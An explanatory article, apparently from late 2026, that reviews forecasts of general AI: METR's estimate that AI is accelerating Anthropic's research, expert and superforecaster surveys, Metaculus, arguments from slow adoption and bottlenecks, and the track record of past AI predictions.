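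Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. The company had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that the hidden case was stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

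Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". A model crosses it when overall progress is, or will be, twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the company had already met it. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

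### How AI research speeds itself up

To double the pace of AI progress, researchers have to more than double their speed, as Cotra's post explains. AI improves partly because developers train models with more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate and total progress doubles from two units to four, algorithms have to contribute three units instead of one. If algorithms used to contribute two units out of three, doubling the total to six requires them to contribute five, which is 2.5 times as much. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes a factor of 2 to 3.

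Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model from economics in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers then use up the easy ideas faster, so they need still more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work as if AI made them ten times as fast at everything they do. Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. This agreement is weak support, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up and Cotra's figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

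The speedup matters to forecasts because it could compound. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, which also depends on computing power, and the total effort produces more capable AI. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how large each round of improvement is compared with the one before. If each round makes possible another 1.2 times as large, the rounds keep growing, but if the next is only 0.8 times as large, they shrink and together add up to only five times the first.

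Davidson thought METR's findings were strong evidence that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. The first could happen without the second, since a company could replace all its researchers with AI and each further improvement could still take as long as the last.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

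They first estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly what one gets by attributing to AI 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. They then used several methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
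| Extend Anthropic's data on the share of research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedups that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that reach 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The fourth method gives later dates if the runs also have to match a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from Anthropic and an error in METR's estimate would affect several at once. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 by November. If a reliable forecast made a measurement very unlikely, that is some reason to doubt the measurement. METR's range allows for a smaller speedup. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution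 is a factor of 1.24. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

In forecasting their dates, Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, though they want companies and governments to slow it.

### What could stop the loop

Computing power is the most obvious limit. In Cotra's formula, more labour can always make up for a shortage of it, since a hundred times as much labour gives ten times the progress. That may not hold in real research. If researchers spend 20% of a project waiting for experiments that more labour cannot shorten, even infinitely fast researchers could finish it only five times faster.

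Davidson argues that a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest version of this objection, that a lack of computing power would already have slowed progress. A limit could still take effect later. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, and researchers can't find or test those without more chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic removed.

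AI is also weaker at work that is hard to check, such as choosing a research direction, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score answers. METR's November tests included such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

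These results are directly relevant to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would have to choose its own research directions. Supporters of short forecasts can reply that much of AI research is easy to check, because a new training method either improves a model's scores or doesn't. An AI with mediocre judgment could try a hundred ideas and keep the few that work. But each attempt uses computing power, so poor judgment makes the first limit worse. An AI that excelled at raising scores might also improve mainly at work that can be scored, and so fall short of general AI.

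### What the companies expect

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 goal covers one kind of work and is not a forecast of AGI. OpenAI added that its staff still set research priorities, and that overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in code and experiments.

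Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that "powerful AI", which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could be one or two years away but might take considerably longer. The same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind stood by his estimate of about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Amodei's date is one he considers possible, while Hassabis's is a median, so their forecasts are closer than they first appear.

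All three companies benefit when investors, customers and recruits believe that general AI is near. Anthropic made its statement about acceleration in a filing shortly before it sold shares to the public, though a company can face legal action for misleading investors in such a filing. The leaders' forecasts still deserve some weight, because they have seen unreleased models and internal data that outside panels, whose median forecasts are near 2050, have not. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that there would be good reason to doubt automated coding by 2029 if nobody at these companies expected it. They give the insiders' optimism only modest weight, since many other researchers expect automated coding to take longer.

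## Surveys and arguments that put general AI decades away

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The latest survey, from 2024, drew 1,580 respondents who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

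The headline date in the 2023 survey was 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey but still decades away. Most members of the AI Futures Project expect an AI that outdoes the best human researchers about twenty years before 2047.

### Who answers the surveys

AI Impacts invites every author it can contact from a set of leading venues, two in the early surveys and six in 2023. To keep people with strong views about the future of AI from dominating the sample, it does not reveal the topic in the invitation, pays respondents and sends many reminders. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends these methods against critics, including those who think the response rate is too low.

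In the 2023 survey, 15% of the people invited took part. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a 4% response rate. So 15% is respectable, but the sample may still be unrepresentative. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the concern that researchers optimistic about the field's potential may be more likely to respond, which would make the forecast dates too early.

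AI Impacts compared the demographics of respondents with those of many people who didn't respond. This can show whether researchers from one region, for example, are underrepresented, but not whether people who expect slow progress are. Non-respondents outnumbered respondents by nearly six to one, so the typical AI researcher's view could differ noticeably from the typical respondent's.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company staff that AI would set off explosive growth. Company staff may know more because they see unreleased models, but people who expect fast progress may also be more likely to join these companies. A survey of published authors includes many academics,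 so it may give later dates for general AI than a survey of company staff would.

### One milestone, two dates

The 2023 survey asked about general AI in two ways. Some researchers forecast when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Others forecast when machines will be able to do the same in every occupation, or "full automation of labor". Both questions were about feasibility, not about when employers will replace workers.

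Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation of occupations should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet the combined median was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. AI Impacts assigned the question versions at random, so differences between the two groups of researchers are very unlikely to explain the gap, and the wording and surrounding questions must account for nearly all of it. Researchers who forecast full automation first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had to name one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date than thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

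Forecasts also depend on whether respondents answer with a number of years or a probability. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable the milestone was within a given number of years. Adamczewski (2024) reports the median answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within a longer period |
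|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 20 years | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

Researchers asked for a number of years typically gave HLMI even odds of arriving by 2043. Those asked for a probability gave it only a 30% chance by that year and didn't reach even odds until 2063. Neither way of asking is obviously better, so AI Impacts keeps using both. But if a small change in a question can move the answer by 20 years, many researchers probably don't have a settled forecast and are working one out as they answer.

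### How thousands of answers become one date

The dates 2047 and 2116 are the result of a calculation with four steps:

1. Each researcher gives three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 50 years.
2. The analysts fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each researcher's points. The curve gives a probability for every future year. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three points.
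3. For each year, the analysts average the probabilities from all the curves.
4. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

The average forecast can differ a lot from the view of the researcher in the middle. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 90%, 30%, 20% and 15%. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the headline date, although the median is 30% and three of the five think HLMI will probably take longer.

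Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers using the median instead of the average, pooling the questions about tasks and occupations, and fitting curves that pass through all three of a researcher's points. The first two changes affected the result substantially, but the better-fitting curves made little difference. The table compares this method with Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original one, which gives 2110 for occupations instead of the published 2116.

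| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, every task | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original, every occupation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was a better choice than the average, and only moderate confidence in pooling the two questions. Pooling is hard to justify logically, because if two answers contradict each other, there is no particular reason to think a date halfway between them is right. But Adamczewski found that people had reported 2047 far more widely than the later date for occupations, and pooling does correct this bias in how the survey is used.

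Researchers also disagree more than any single curve shows. In the pooled results, the middle half of researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. Adamczewski therefore recommends giving a range, from 2048 to 2103, instead of a single year.

### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all the questions the same as in 2016 and 2022, so a quirk of wording should affect each survey in much the same way. This makes changes between the surveys more informative than any one forecast date.

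The combined forecast for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the first results from 2022, according to *2022 AI expert survey results*. In the 2023 survey it moved forward to 2047, so the expected wait fell from 37 years to 24. The most likely reason is the release of ChatGPT between those two surveys. Expanding the survey from two venues to six may also have contributed, because it brought in different researchers.

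Forecasts of when occupations would be fully automated also moved earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in the 2016 survey were 50 years for a 10% chance of full automation, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. In 2023 the median answers to the same question were 40, 70 and 100 years. The researchers still expected a long wait, but they were much more confident that full automation would happen within a century.

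### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 compared AGI with the top 10% of experts and capped its cost at five times that of a human. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the full definition, which also requires the system to be on sale and to reach this standard in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each.

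The word "every" makes this demanding. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers, accountants and doctors at their desk work, but was only average at editing novels, would not count. A footnote in the same report instead requires better than "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard of skill is higher, but it allows the system to be weak in a few occupations.

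The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and their median year was 2047.

Those years leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The table includes it.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
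|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The plain median is around 2057, about halfway between 2050 and 2065 and seven years later than the date most people quote. This is only approximate, because it combines the median answers to two questions, and the panellists who think AGI may never come might also be the ones who expect it latest.

The panellists gave a distant date for AGI, but they thought AI could transform society well before it met the panel's definition. The institute asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 70% chance that it would at least match "the technology of the century", a level that includes electricity.

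### Forecasting what a panel will agree on

The experts forecast whether and when more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI existed, rather than when it would arrive. This makes the question clear to settle, since nobody has a test that covers every office job. But each panellist has to predict both the technology and other people's opinion of it.

A system might meet the definition for years before anyone had gathered evidence from enough occupations to persuade most of the panel. Panellists might also accept a system too early, if it impressed them so much that they ignored its failures in a few jobs. Late acceptance seems more likely with a definition this strict, because a doubter needs only one occupation in which the system falls short. If so, the panel's dates are somewhat later than when it actually expects the technology to arrive.

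An earlier LEAP question caused confusion of this kind. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but corrected this after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that it misreported the result. The share isn't a probability, because a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The AGI question avoids this mistake because panellists give the probability of a definite event, although that event is still a vote.

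The LEAP results also fit poorly with the AI Impacts survey. HLMI is the harder milestone in most respects. It covers physical as well as mental work, and it requires machines to do every task instead of 90% of them. The machines must also be cheaper than people, whereas under LEAP's definition they can cost five times as much. Yet researchers in 2023 gave HLMI a median of 2047, about ten years before LEAP's plain median. LEAP's requirements that a system beat the top 10% of professionals and win a vote can explain part of this gap. The rest probably reflects differences between the two groups and the effects of wording.

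### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts that anyone can post. About 1,800 people have forecast when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". In mid-March 2026 their median forecast was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the page, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

The forecast date for general AI has moved both earlier and later. The median was April 2030 in an older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), when the question had about 1,500 forecasters. By October 2025, the median was June 2033, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

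The Metaculus question defines general AI by a list of tests, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, uses the same list. A single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to identify it as a machine and can send it images and audio. It also has to do well on exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car from a kit. At least some people can do each of these tasks.

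These tests are quite unlike LEAP's. A system could pass them all without being able to replace a single professional, and one that outdid every office worker would fail if it couldn't control a robot well enough to build the car. Current language models have already mastered exam questions and programming puzzles of this kind, so the date now depends mainly on robotics and on how hard the judges try. The September 2032 forecast and LEAP's conditional median of 2050, 18 years later, are therefore predictions of different events. Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, so people who follow AI closely and expect fast progress may be over-represented.

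### Forecasts from before autumn 2026

All these forecasts predate autumn 2026, so none of the respondents had seen GPT-6 Astra, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis or METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The latest AI Impacts survey is from 2024, the one by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence is from 2025, and LEAP's AGI forecasts are from April and May 2026.

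Some of LEAP's forecasts began to look too low even before the survey closed. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. In October, Todd (2026) concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that both experts and superforecasters had been too cautious over the previous 18 months. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts now thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

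A new survey would probably give earlier dates, as the 2023 survey did after ChatGPT. The size of the shift would depend on why respondents chose late dates. Those who doubted that models could do original mathematics have a strong reason to change their forecasts, and much more reason than those who thought software would improve quickly but that mastering every occupation would take decades.

### The argument from slow adoption

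Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades, so "normal" here doesn't mean unimportant.

Some scholars distinguish four processes in the spread of a new technology: researchers invent new methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt to them. Each has its own pace, so faster invention doesn't automatically speed up the rest. When factories first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and left everything else in place. The big gains in productivity came only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around small motors on individual machines.

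Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. One of their examples is a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it at a hospital, it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Hospitals that have been through this will want a lot of evidence before they trust the next system.

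Workplace surveys support the claim that use of AI remains limited. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption of generative AI in the United States "widespread but shallow". Workers use it in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers do.

One reply is that earlier technologies are a poor guide to a system as capable as a person. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to benefit from electric motors, but a company can take on a new employee without reorganising itself. The company could adopt an AI system in the same way if the system could read the company's documents, ask questions and learn the job. This reply is persuasive for work people already do remotely, but less so where the law requires a licensed human or someone has to be liable for mistakes.

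A more basic reply is that slow adoption doesn't delay AGI under most definitions. AI Impacts asks what will be feasible, and LEAP asks what a system on the market can do. AGI could exist for years before most companies used it. Bick and colleagues found that people doing very similar work differ in whether they use AI, which suggests that its ability isn't always what limits its use. The argument is therefore much stronger as a forecast of when AI will transform the economy than of when AGI will arrive. The two dates coincide only if AGI is defined by the work AI has actually taken over.

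### Physical and institutional bottlenecks

Narayanan and Kapoor also think developers can't build systems that do consequential work well without experience of that work, which is slow to collect and so would delay AGI. Developers of self-driving cars had to test them on real roads for years, extending their use only as their safety record allowed. A program can learn chess by playing millions of games against itself, because losing does no harm, but it can't learn surgery or diplomacy that way. Much of the knowledge in organisations is also unwritten, so a model can't learn it from text.

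Experiments impose a similar delay. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, seven of them in clinical trials, an AI that designed the drug instantly would still leave seven years of trials. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found signs of this in a survey of more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, while about 25% said theirs had shrunk. If a scientist works 40 hours a week, saving seven means doing the same work in 33, a speedup of about 1.2 times. That is useful, but far below the tenfold speedups that people at Anthropic report for their own research.

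Those who expect general AI soon answer that AI research avoids most of these delays. The experiments run on computers, a company can use its own models without asking a regulator, and researchers can tell within hours or weeks whether a new training method is better. They argue that once AI has automated that research, it could find ways to learn other kinds of work from much less experience. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had accelerated supports the first claim. Nobody has yet tested the second on work where feedback takes years.

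The bottlenecks therefore matter most for definitions that require mastery of every occupation. A system could be better than any human at programming and mathematics by 2028 and still need years of experience in hospitals, courts and building sites before it outperformed the people who work there. In that case, early dates for automated AI research and late dates for AGI as LEAP defines it could both be correct.

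### Modest economic effects

If AI were close to general intelligence, one might expect it to have raised productivity dramatically by now. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used a short calculation to argue in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that the gains would stay small for a decade:

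productivity gain = share of tasks AI could affect × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. He estimated that automating 23% of those tasks would be profitable within ten years and would cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the three figures gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7% over the decade.

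The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are based on the AI of 2023. If AI could affect 80% of tasks, three-quarters of those were worth automating and automation halved their cost, the same formula would give 30%. The formula is an approximation that holds only for small changes, so 30% isn't a forecast, but it shows that the result depends almost entirely on how capable AI is assumed to become. The calculation assumes that AGI won't arrive within the decade, so it can't be used as evidence that AGI is far away.

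The gap between benchmark scores and economic results is better evidence that general AI will arrive slowly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) partly attribute this gap to benchmarks, which favour tasks that are easy to grade and which developers sometimes train for. To get closer to real work, they gave models tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves, and the researchers judged the results as they would a colleague's.

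The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt by Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch. The two sets of tasks differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that practical ability is rising quickly even where economic statistics show little change. A score of 65% also helps explain why the statistics lag, because someone who understands the subject still has to find and fix the third of a report that is wrong. For some tasks, that takes nearly as long as doing the work from scratch.

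## How past forecasts of AI have fared

Current forecasts of general AI run from 2027 to the second half of the century. The accuracy of earlier forecasts is one guide to how far to trust these. Several founders of the field expected machines to match people by the 1980s or 1990s and were badly wrong. Since early 2025, most forecasters have instead underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### The founders' predictions

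In the best-known early forecast, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He first published this in a 1960 essay, so the deadline was 1980, though people usually date the forecast to 1965, when he included it in a book.

Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts and found that Simon's next sentence is important. Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, because of comparative advantage. If a machine does ten times as much accounting as a person but only twice as much gardening, a business with few machines gains most by using them for accounting and hiring people to garden, even though the machines are better at both. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative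 Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that Simon's predictions about work had held up remarkably well. But Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do was still wrong, since no machine in 1980 could do more than a small part of the work that people did.

Simon also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, thirty years after his deadline.

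Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is about thirty years, he was wrong too. He probably did not make the more extreme forecast that people often attribute to him. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quoted him as saying that "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up". The article is unreliable in other ways. It calls Turing "Ronald". It also describes a robot travelling along a corridor and pushing a ramp into place, but Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said his team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

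In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. The targets were slightly different, but after eleven years of research his expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24.

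Other scientists were more cautious. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked whether he would live long enough to see it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. More than half were too optimistic, but only about a quarter were as optimistic as Simon and Minsky.

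Muehlhauser concluded that the AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", narrow programs that followed rules taken from human specialists. One of them saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring computer orders. Many companies were disappointed with expert systems. Few researchers had said that these programs would lead to human-level AI, although critics sometimes cite the boom as another example of failed predictions about general AI.

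### Ninety-five dated predictions

Judging how forecasters do in general takes more than a few famous quotations. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and tested two popular theories about the dates.

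One theory is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The other theory, that people always predict AI is about 20 years away, fit the predictions better. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive.

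They had expected this result because research had found that experts judge best when they make the same kind of decision many times and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may wait decades for a single answer.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert intuition, not whether an expert had made it. As a result, both groups included Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, among others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field.

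| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| **All** | **36%** | **22%** |

The groups clearly differ, although each is small. The difference doesn't show which group is most accurate. Researchers working on general AI may know more, or they may have been optimists from the start.

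The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts by individuals in a version of this collection came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or people whom one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Forecasts from machine-learning researchers might have given different dates.

A cluster of predictions that AI is about 20 years away isn't necessarily an error. Someone who predicted in 2012 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was pointing to 2028 to 2037, which many forecasters now find plausible. It is more troubling that the cluster barely moved over time. AI Impacts points out that old and new predictions, apart from the very earliest, are spread out in much the same way, which is weak evidence that forecasters were not responding much to events in between.

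Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady effort, which people can often predict, from progress that requires a new insight, which they usually can't. Their example of the second kind was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In a December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. Less than two years after the survey, in July 2026, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that had been open since 1939, and other mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). In September, OpenAI produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a Millennium Prize problem.

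A median of 2054 allows for an earlier date, so the early result alone doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable. Forecasts given as probabilities are easier to score. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, had estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most confident quarter of experts put it at 81% and the least confident quarter at 30%.

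A common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Here the event happened, 14 years before the deadline, so a forecast of 81% scores 0.04 and one of 30% scores 0.49. The least confident experts would have scored better by forecasting 50%. But one event can't show that a forecaster is generally bad, because things with a 30% chance should happen fairly often.

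Todd compared many kinds of forecasts with AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were only a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. The table gives some of the forecasts, including two that Todd made as a member of LEAP.

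| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

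Todd's two benchmark forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist was even further off.

The errors look larger in percentage points than in time. Benchmark scores tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. Todd had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. FrontierMath scores had reached 40% by the end of 2025, so the 32% forecast was about a year too late. Todd's forecast of 97% for 2030 looks more than three years too late.

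Todd gives another reason for the errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts were a compromise between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so the errors in the table are partly one error repeated, because anyone who misjudged the trend would have underestimated progress on several measures at once.

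Superforecasters may have done worst because AI is outside their usual subjects. They earned their reputation mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts predicted when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and quickly learn a difficult video game. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Hadshar warned that there was little evidence that superforecasters' skill extended to technical subjects or to forecasts decades ahead.

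Superforecasters have since adjusted their forecasts. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028, earlier than the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037.

Even people who follow AI closely have had to revise their forecasts quickly. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon would be higher than the long-run trend implied, but gave it only a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low.

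### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it gives numbers for particular months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that progress on its quantitative measures was overall about 65% of the predicted pace. Later data, up to July, raised this to about 75%.

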